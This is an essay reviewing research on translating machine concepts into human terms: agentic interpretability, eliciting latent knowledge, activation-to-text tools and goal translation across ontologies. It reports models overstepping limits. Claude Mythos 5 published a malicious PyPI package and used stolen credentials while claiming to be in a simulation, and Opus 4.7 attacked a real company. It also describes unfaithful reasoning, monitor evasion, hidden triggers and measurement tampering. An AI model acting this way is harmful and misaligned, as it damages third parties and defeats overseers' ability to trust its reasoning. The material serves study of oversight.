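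But people also learn to speak without being able to state those laws. They recognize their friends' faces, though no one could describe a face well enough for a stranger to recognize it as reliably. The length argument is therefore stronger against stating a concept than against learning one. People may be able to learn some concepts with very long descriptions from examples, if human brains are good at picking up the patterns involved. Brains are good at recognizing faces, but they may not be good at learning the patterns a network uses to predict turbulence.

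### A model that teaches

If people can learn concepts that nobody can define, it makes sense to look for good teachers as well as good definitions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models do the teaching. In "agentic interpretability", a model actively helps a person understand it over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, and adjusts its explanations to fit. The person gets better at understanding and predicting the model.

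The approach borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance, a range he called the "zone of proximal development". Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor whose pupil understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. The tutor introduces a machine concept under the name "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just within the pupil's reach, and answers questions. The paper doesn't report a trial of such a tutor.

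A trial could test whether the pupil had learned the concept by showing them new positions and asking which are examples of super_chess_37. Suppose half of 20 positions are examples and the pupil classifies 17 correctly. Someone guessing at random would do this well only about once in 800 attempts, so the pupil has almost certainly learned something.

But the pupil may have learned only a human approximation, as may the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans. If the concept usually applies when a rook is on an open file, a pupil who has only learned to look for such rooks could also get 17 right. The test therefore needs positions in which the machine's concept and the obvious human substitute give different answers. The grandmasters took no such test, and it would be hard to design one without a good idea of which substitutes people are likely to use.

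Kim and colleagues see evaluation as a major challenge for another reason. The pupil's answers shape the lesson, so two pupils may receive quite different lessons, and researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or change only one part of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the pupil. This would be cheap, but it seems risky for concepts in M minus H, because a model might find a concept easy for the same reason the teacher does. Success with a model as the pupil would then be weak evidence that a person could learn the concept.

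The model may also teach a similar human concept instead of its own, even if it is a patient and helpful tutor. In the earlier example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method but described the method taught in schools. As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest changing the model's internal activity while it explains itself, then checking whether its explanations fit the observed effects. They compare this to surgeons talking with a patient during brain surgery.

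They acknowledge that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could teach selectively, and even an honest conversation may miss important parts of how a model works. For high-stakes safety questions, they think examining the model's internals directly may be more suitable.

### New words for machine concepts

A concept is easier to teach when it has a name. But people can have a concept without a word for it, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. English speakers can see the difference between lighter and darker blue even though English uses "blue" for both, while Russian has a separate basic word for each. Pierucci and colleagues also cite research in which giving people verbal labels changed how well they could tell unfamiliar textures apart by touch. So new words might help people notice distinctions as well as talk about them.

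John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed giving language models such words in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word and adjust only its list until the word produces the behaviour they want, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. People can then use the word in ordinary requests. In initial tests, one new word let people control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

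Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord extended the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for concepts including flattery and deliberately incorrect answers, and the words again changed the model's behaviour as intended. They then asked the model what each word meant. To check each answer, they replaced the word with the model's description and measured whether the description had the same effect.

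Some descriptions passed this test but made little sense to people. For a word that produced very short answers, the model gave the synonym "lack". Asking for a "lack answer" did shorten the model's replies, although few English speakers would expect it to. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. If a model is used to check explanations, a description can pass because it works for the model, even if it doesn't help a person understand anything.

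These experiments show that people can attach a word to something inside a model and use the word to change what the model does. The trained words mostly stood for things people already understand, such as length and flattery, so the experiments don't yet show that people can learn a machine's concept this way. A harder test would be to train a word for one of a network's unexplained features and then test whether people could learn to apply it.

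Even then, people could use the word without having learned the concept. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, though he used both words correctly in conversation and could rely on experts to tell the trees apart. People could be in the same position with machine concepts. An engineer might ask for a design with more of a quality the machine had named, and get a better design every time, while only the machine could tell which designs have that quality.

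### Go players after AlphaGo

The largest body of evidence about learning from superhuman machines comes from Go. Hall and Vold argue that people should treat AlphaGo as a teacher and study how it won. Professional players have had a strong incentive to do this since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined whether superhuman AI had improved the decisions of professional Go players. They used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. If the program's move would give a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player has lost three percentage points.

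The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded games more often, and their new moves were better than those introduced before the programs. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023). The improvement was largest early in the game, and younger players gained more than older ones.

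Neither study is a controlled experiment, since nobody kept a random group of professionals away from the programs. Still, an unrelated change is unlikely to have ended decades of little progress at just that time. The studies are good evidence that professionals learned something useful from machines, but what they learned is less clear.

The players may have memorized good moves. This would help most in the opening, where similar positions come up often, and Choi and colleagues found the largest gains there. One of the best-known changes in professional play is the early corner invasion, in which a player takes territory in the corner and lets the opponent build a wall of stones facing the centre. Many professionals used to think this gave the opponent too much, but it became common after the programs played it repeatedly.

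A player could copy the invasion without knowing why it works. One way to test this is to make the wall more valuable, perhaps by adding stones that it would support. A player who understands the move should then hesitate, while one who has memorized it will probably play it anyway. A player who understands it should also be able to continue well after an unexpected reply.

There is some evidence that professionals did more than memorize the programs' moves. Henrik Karlsson's essay *After AI beat them, professional go players got better and more creative* reports an estimate from Shin's research that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorized from the programs, and the other 60% came from moves that differed from the programs' choices but were better than such moves used to be.

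Karlsson also notes that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when the open-source program Leela Zero became available. Until then, players could study little more than the moves in published games. With Leela Zero, they could try any position and see which continuations the program was analyzing. The timing suggests that players learn more from testing positions on a program than from studying its published games, which fits the case for interactive teaching.

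However, better play doesn't require a new concept. The professionals may have only corrected how much they valued familiar things, such as a corner or a wall. People can also improve by working with a machine they don't fully understand. According to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, today's top chess grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation because of their work with engines, even though the engines often play in ways that nobody fully understands.

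### Whether the method extends to science

Been Kim, who co-wrote the grandmaster study and the work on new words, spent years trying to explain neural networks directly. In 2018, she showed that popular methods of interpreting them did not explain how the networks work, according to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). She later gave up on describing a whole network and tried instead to teach people at least some of its knowledge. Grace Huckins tells this story in *The Prediction Revolution* (2026), which MIT Technology Review excerpted in November.

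The excerpt cautions that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also probably be dissatisfied with a method they could use but not explain to colleagues. Vzglyad attributes this doubt to Kim, while Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) presents it as the magazine's. Both report that success is not guaranteed and that Kim considers the attempt urgent, partly because she wants her children to be able to understand things deeply for themselves.

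Biology may offer a partial equivalent to chess. Biologists could study proteins that activate an unexplained feature of a network, then try to predict which new proteins will activate it. This would test whether they had learned the network's distinction, but not whether the distinction is a good one. Chess players can quickly test a surprising plan by playing it out with an engine, but each laboratory test of what the feature implies about real proteins might take months.

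Mario Krenn, the physicist who helped to design gravitational-wave detectors by computer, worries about what happens if such efforts fail. He told Huckins that computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Logan Wright of Yale University also expects AI to design an experiment before long that people can't understand, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*.

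Recent results make these predictions more plausible but don't confirm them. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Its initial score was lower because several of the human answers contained subtle errors, which the model pointed out. This shows that a machine can outperform the experts who set a problem. But the experts could follow its corrections and had already solved versions of these problems, so the test provides little evidence about physics that people can't understand.

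Krenn and Champion (2026) are more hopeful in one respect, arguing that whenever a machine answers a question that people could not, its solution must contain new ideas that people can learn from, though this can be extremely hard. That seems too strong as a general rule. A chess endgame tablebase answers many questions that no grandmaster could, and much of it may contain no idea that can be stated more briefly than the table itself. The rule is more plausible for Krenn's own work, where a finished experiment consists of a limited number of familiar parts.

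Scientists can also use things they don't understand. Asimov Press gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors can rely on it because of decades of trials and experience with patients. People could come to trust a machine's discovery in the same way, but that would not give Krenn the understanding he wants from physics.

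Krenn thinks that new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break incomprehensible solutions into manageable pieces. This should work well for solutions with a few separable parts, like the detectors, but perhaps not for ones that depend on thousands of small effects acting together.

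## Translating the machine's model into human terms

People who can't learn a machine's concepts may still get useful answers from it. A patient who knows no anatomy can get a useful answer from a surgeon about whether an operation will help, as long as the surgeon understands the question and answers honestly. With a machine, something has to translate its world model into human terms, and people need a way to check the translation.

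### A diamond and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then searches many possible plans and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

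Many of these plans would be too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the theft into account somewhere in its calculations. Information that affects the prediction but doesn't appear in it is called latent knowledge.

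An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe, and reports that.

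| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief hides the theft behind a photograph with visible edges | A photograph of the diamond | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

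The training data can't include the last row with the right label, because the people writing the labels would label it incorrectly. Adding more cases like the other three wouldn't help training distinguish the two reporters, since both answer all of them correctly. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator. If a tired labeller overlooks the edges of the photograph and writes "safe", the human simulator reproduces the mistake, and training penalizes the direct translator for its correct answer.

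The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which one model's concepts can be translated into another's, but training may not find a translation even when one exists.

### Better labels, simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues test proposals by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes.

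One proposal is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but a viewer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, so notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

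Unfortunately, another bad reporter could also match the operator's labels by checking for all 100 weaknesses, as a viewer with unlimited patience would. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could help operators discover facts that a predictor relies on and create harder training cases. This may not be enough, because learning to predict may take much less computing than learning to explain. A future version of AlphaFold might predict how a protein folds after far less training than a system would need to explain why it folds that way. If so, a predictor could rely on facts that people and their assistants couldn't discover with a similar amount of computing, and none of the training labels would reflect those facts.

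Other proposals keep the same labels but favour some reporters over others. One is to penalise complexity. This should favour a direct translator, which needs only to define some human concepts in the predictor's terms, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The translator may then have to grow, while the human simulator can stay the same size. To report how many people are in a room, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms to molecules to people. At some point, simulating a human viewer becomes simpler than translating.

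Researchers could instead penalize a reporter for using the later stages of the predictor's calculation. A human simulator needs the finished footage, which comes last, but a translator can stop once the predictor has calculated that the diamond is gone. The penalty fails if a skilled thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is not yet certain. A reporter that stops when it can determine either what is true or what people will believe can finish at this point, and it will answer "safe".

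These counterexamples don't show that training would usually produce a bad reporter. They also treat the predictor as a Bayes net, a tidy diagram of variables linked by probabilities, and no real neural network is one. Christiano and colleagues accept this but doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporters any easier to train.

### A model with no diamond in it

The problem is hardest when the predictor's ontology differs from ours. In another proposal, a computer searches for the change to people's world model that would most improve their predictions, so that they can label cases knowing as much as the predictor does. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". People who adopted it could predict the footage extremely well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was safe.

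A superhuman AI's world model might describe only atoms where people see solid objects. It might also use larger units than people do, forecasting events from principles about how ideas spread through society without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the machine's variables are neither smaller parts of human concepts nor summaries of them.

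Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes translation hopeless. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the program. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules unaided, but perhaps only a few years to find themselves in the running simulation, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. Nobody has worked out how people would recognize the right match for *any* model they might receive. In 2021, they were unsure whether this problem made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

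Even a complete solution to the problem that Christiano and colleagues pose would leave much of what only the machine understands (M minus H) untranslated. They ask only for honest answers to questions with a clear meaning, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A direct translator would report that the diamond was stolen even if the thief had used physics unknown to people, but it wouldn't explain the physics or answer questions that nobody knew to ask.

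### Models trained to give wrong answers

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says the usual way to find out what a model has learned is some variation on asking it. That doesn't work if the model's answers are false, so researchers have trained models to give false answers and then tried to recover the truth from their internal activity.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". They used linear probes to look for the correct answers, and scored the probes by how often a true statement got a higher reading than a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between prompts without "Bob" and prompts with it. For example, if the score were 1.0 without "Bob" and 0.2 with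 it, the method would bring it back up to 0.91. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method recovered 75% of the gap.

Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built a test closer to the vault scenario in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example in their four text datasets comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to determine whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

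These results are encouraging because they show that a method trained on easy cases can sometimes work on harder ones. But in both studies the researchers knew the truth and could state it in ordinary words, and the models had learned from human text. Neither study tests a predictor that has no variable for what people are asking about.

### Activity turned into words

Newer tools turn a language model's internal activity directly into words:

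| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it | What it leaves untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Internal activity and a question | An answer | Questions with known answers | Not measured |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activity at one point in a text | A few short paragraphs | Rebuilding the activity from the text | About 20–40% of the variation |
| Jacobian lens | Activity at one point in a text | A ranked list of words | Swapping concepts and watching the output | At least 90% of the variation |

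Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced *activation oracles*, language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activity. Researchers train an oracle on questions they can already answer, for example because they instructed the other model to discuss quantum mechanics. An oracle is therefore very similar to ARC's reporter and has the same weakness, since people can train it only on what they can label.

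In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles with a simple version of the method. Rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one invented an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. An oracle can use the question to build a plausible answer even when the answer isn't in the activity.

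The main subject of their paper, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no questions. It starts from two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activity at one point in a text, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Write *h* for the original activity, *ĥ* for the reconstruction and *h̄* for the average activity over many texts. The score is

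1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the squared distance from the activity to its average is typically 10, and the squared distance from the activity to its reconstruction is typically 3, the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the missing 20–40% may be noise, and some may be ordinary detail that didn't fit, since each description had fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking can't be put into words. The part the reconstructor recovers may not be fully translated either, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French.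 The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the training objective doesn't require human language. The researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. That text may have been closer to the machine's own terms, or it may have been an arbitrary code.

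Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the readable summaries by reading the original text and imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore begins by learning what a well-informed reader would guess, which makes it uncomfortably close to a human simulator. Later training rewards it for describing the actual activity, but the researchers warn that it could still infer things the activity doesn't contain.

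The researchers also checked some descriptions by changing the model's activity. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began with someone grabbing a carrot. Before it wrote the second line, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to make the corresponding change in the model's activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

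### What a model is in a position to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words at all. Their *Jacobian lens* is the method, described earlier, that matches each word to a direction in a model's activity. Write *h* for the activity at one layer, *y* for the activity at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later, and *W* for the table of numbers that converts last-layer activity into a score for every word. Then, apart from a rescaling step,

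*J* = average of ∂*y*/∂*h*

word scores = *W J h*

The derivative measures how much a tiny change in *h* would change *y*. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts to find words that the activity makes the model ready to output in general, rather than in one particular context. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens produced "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though the model was writing only about the painting.

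The *J-space* is their name for the part of the activity made up of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity, and for individual concepts it typically accounted for 6–7%.

This small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model picked an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers edited the model's activity between these steps to try to replace its choice with another item, such as soccer with rugby. When they edited only the J-space part of the two concepts, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Editing the rest by the same amount did this in only 5% of trials, while using the lens directions themselves did it in 88%.

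Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked Claude's J-space, the model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost more complex abilities. Most of what a model does therefore seems to happen outside the part it can easily report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model, but nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models.

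The other 90% can include concepts familiar to people, because the lens does not detect every concept the model uses. In one example, the model was given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. "Adjective" appeared among the lens's top words when the task was to name the part of speech, but not when the task was to supply the word. The model correctly chose an adjective in the second case, so it used the distinction both times. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network.

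Pierucci and colleagues suggest that both tools could help measure how much of a model's internal organization can be put into words. The two figures are very different because the tools measure different things. For example, a paragraph can describe the grammar of an unfinished sentence, while the J-space contains only what the model is ready to say. Neither figure estimates the size of M minus H.

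### Fluent descriptions and true ones

An autoencoder that can only output words will describe any activity, even activity that no words fit. In the earlier example from Pierucci and colleagues, "violated expectation" only roughly described a hypothetical feature. An autoencoder might well output that phrase, which would be fluent but would miss what the network tracks.

The reconstruction score probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If the feature accounted for 0.5% of the variation in activity, a description that missed it completely could score 0.695 instead of 0.700.

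Checking individual claims is also difficult. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made many false claims about the text the model had read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and true claims were more likely to recur at nearby points in the text. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

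People could identify these errors because they could read the passage, but they have no such record of what the model was doing with it. Running the autoencoder repeatedly wouldn't help with the imagined feature, since it would probably write "violated expectation" every time. An intervention based on that phrase might also work fairly well, just as asking for a "lack answer" shortened a model's replies even though the phrase made little sense to people.

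Researchers could use a better test, like the one for the chess pupil. They would give people the description, ask them to predict which of 100 new texts will activate the feature, and compare the predictions with the feature's recorded activity. Some of the texts would violate expectations but leave the feature inactive. If people were right about 70 texts and did no better with any amount of practice, the description would be missing something, however convincing it sounded.

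A test should therefore be able to distinguish a fluent but inadequate description from an accurate one, though a failed test wouldn't show that no accurate description exists. The test also requires researchers to isolate the feature being described. An autoencoder doesn't isolate features, because it describes the activity as a whole and nobody can trace a sentence in the description back to one part of the activity.

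Some information may also be inaccessible to any tool that relies on the model to put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even when researchers can detect it by examining the network's internals.

### A model that wrote it was in a simulation

The most convenient translation is the reasoning that many models already write out before they act, but it can leave out important things. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions) offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal activity. When the researchers edited "reward"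 to "penalty" in those descriptions and changed the activity to match, odd answers became more common. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

The reasoning a model does write down can also be misleading. In 2026, several Claude models did exercises that required them to break into a fictional target's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

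Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the organizations that certified its connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) stated that Claude believed the registry was part of the simulation.

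In a longer assessment published later, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had by then rerun the model from various points in the exercise, changing the evidence it saw. If Mythos 5 had published the package only because it believed the internet was a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have made it stop. Such signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

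Other evidence counts against taking the written reasoning at face value. Several times, Mythos 5 responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

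The same kind of experiment gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another exercise. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its stated assumption therefore seems to have influenced its actions.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth, since a model strongly biased towards the simulation theory might also ignore all but the clearest evidence. Analysis of its internal activity only "weakly suggested" that its statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which could be true whether or not it knew the truth.

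People can easily understand the difference between a real network and a simulated one. Yet Anthropic couldn't say with confidence what the model believed, even though it had the model's complete written reasoning, had access to its internals and could rerun it as often as it liked. Establishing what a model believes should be even harder when the belief involves a concept that people don't have.

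Automated monitors can make the same mistake as the July report. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Like the people watching the vault's camera, they relied on evidence that the system itself had produced.

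Anthropic also recreated parts of the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, but this time they were right, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

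## Goals defined over concepts that people do not share

Anthropic couldn't establish what Mythos 5 believed about the internet, but it knew what the model was trying to do because the exercise had set the goal. People may not know what a system is trying to do if it forms its own goals during training, or if it interprets a goal from its developers through its own world model.

Any goal depends on a world model. Researchers often describe a goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each state in an agent's model a number, higher for states the agent prefers. A chess program might give 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. *U* can only depend on distinctions that the model makes, so a program that couldn't tell bishops from knights couldn't have the goal of keeping its bishops. If a program had a concept that humans lack (one in M minus H), it could have a goal that no human player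 could state.

De Blanc points out that programmers can write a utility function by hand only if they understand the ontology it refers to. They will usually understand an ontology they designed, but perhaps not one the agent learned from experience. They could avoid the problem by having the agent maximize a reward signal, since the signal stays the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a stand-in for that, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

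### Moving a goal into a better model

De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when a new world model leaves an agent's goal undefined. He tries to resolve such crises by matching the old and new models according to what they predict.

Suppose a robot's model contains two states, outside and inside. Going forward always takes it inside, and going back always takes it outside. Its goal is a function *U* that assigns 1 to inside and 0 to outside. The robot then learns a better model with three states. To keep its goal, it needs a function φ that maps each new state *s* to an old one, so that it can value *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)).

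Write *T*₀(*s*, *a*) for the state that the old model predicts after action *a* in state *s*, and *T*₁(*s*, *a*) for the new model's prediction. A good φ should satisfy

φ(*T*₁(*s*, *a*)) = *T*₀(φ(*s*), *a*)

In words, the robot should get the same answer whether it predicts first and then translates, or translates first and then predicts.

Sometimes only one φ works. Suppose the three new states are outside, inside with the light off, and inside with the light on. Going forward from outside takes the robot inside with the light off, going forward again turns the light on, and going back from either indoor state takes it outside. If φ assigns both indoor states to "inside", the two models agree for all six combinations of state and action. No other assignment does this, so the goal carries over without difficulty.

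Now suppose the new states are outside, doorway and inside, and each action moves the robot one step. In the old model, going forward leads inside and going back leads outside. Going forward from outside now leads to the doorway, so the doorway should count as inside. But going back from inside also leads to the doorway, so it should count as outside. Either choice makes the models disagree about exactly one of the six combinations of state and action, so the match is no longer unique.

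The choice affects what the robot does. If every step uses battery power, a robot that counts the doorway as inside will stop there. This would be fine for an owner who wanted the robot out of the rain, but not for one who wanted to shut the door behind it. Neither model records which of these the owner wanted.

De Blanc's full method also handles uncertainty. It allows φ to spread a new state over several old ones, and adds a function ψ that translates in the other direction. Write *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ for tables of what action *x* does in each model, *A*₀ and *A*₁ for tables of what the agent observes in each state, and *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) for a standard measure of how badly *Q* approximates *P*. The method looks for the φ and ψ that minimize

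Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. But the method split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the agent would have valued the middle of the new corridor about half as much as fully achieving its goal.

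The search also found several solutions that no small change could improve, so different runs could translate the same goal differently. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. In his example, the translation preserved the goal because the agent could see when it had reached the end of the corridor. When a goal refers to something the agent never observes directly, its observations constrain the translation less.

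### Diamonds and carbon-14

The problem remains even when a goal has a clear physical definition. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define exactly as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about what atoms consist of. They want an agent to make diamonds, so they write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with the right bonds. The agent then discovers protons and neutrons, and its best model no longer contains atoms as basic objects. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and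 treats finding a general method for it as an open problem.

The agent could behave strangely without such a method. Suppose it can only consider worlds in which atoms are the basic units. To explain experiments in nuclear physics, it would have to conclude that a huge computer made of atoms is simulating the world it sees. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation. Its predictions about its own observations could still be excellent, so testing them wouldn't reveal the problem with its goal.

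Even an agent that rebinds its goal sensibly has to deal with carbon-14, which has the same six protons as ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds, but has two more neutrons. The old model didn't distinguish the two kinds of carbon, so the old goal doesn't determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities are also deciding how much they should care about chimpanzees, and they can't settle that from facts about chimpanzee brains alone. So carrying a goal into a new ontology may require a value judgement as well as a good match between old and new concepts.

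Asking its programmers what they meant seems like the right policy for the agent, but it first has to find "programmers" in its new model, which may not contain people as basic objects either. According to Arbital, problems of this kind should also arise well before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI could change its representation of diamonds just by finding a more efficient one.

### Human values have the same problem

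People also state their goals in terms of a world model, which may be wrong. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, an AI trying to help this person has nothing in the world to improve. Most human values are less exotic, but they still concern things that people infer and can't sense directly, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy.

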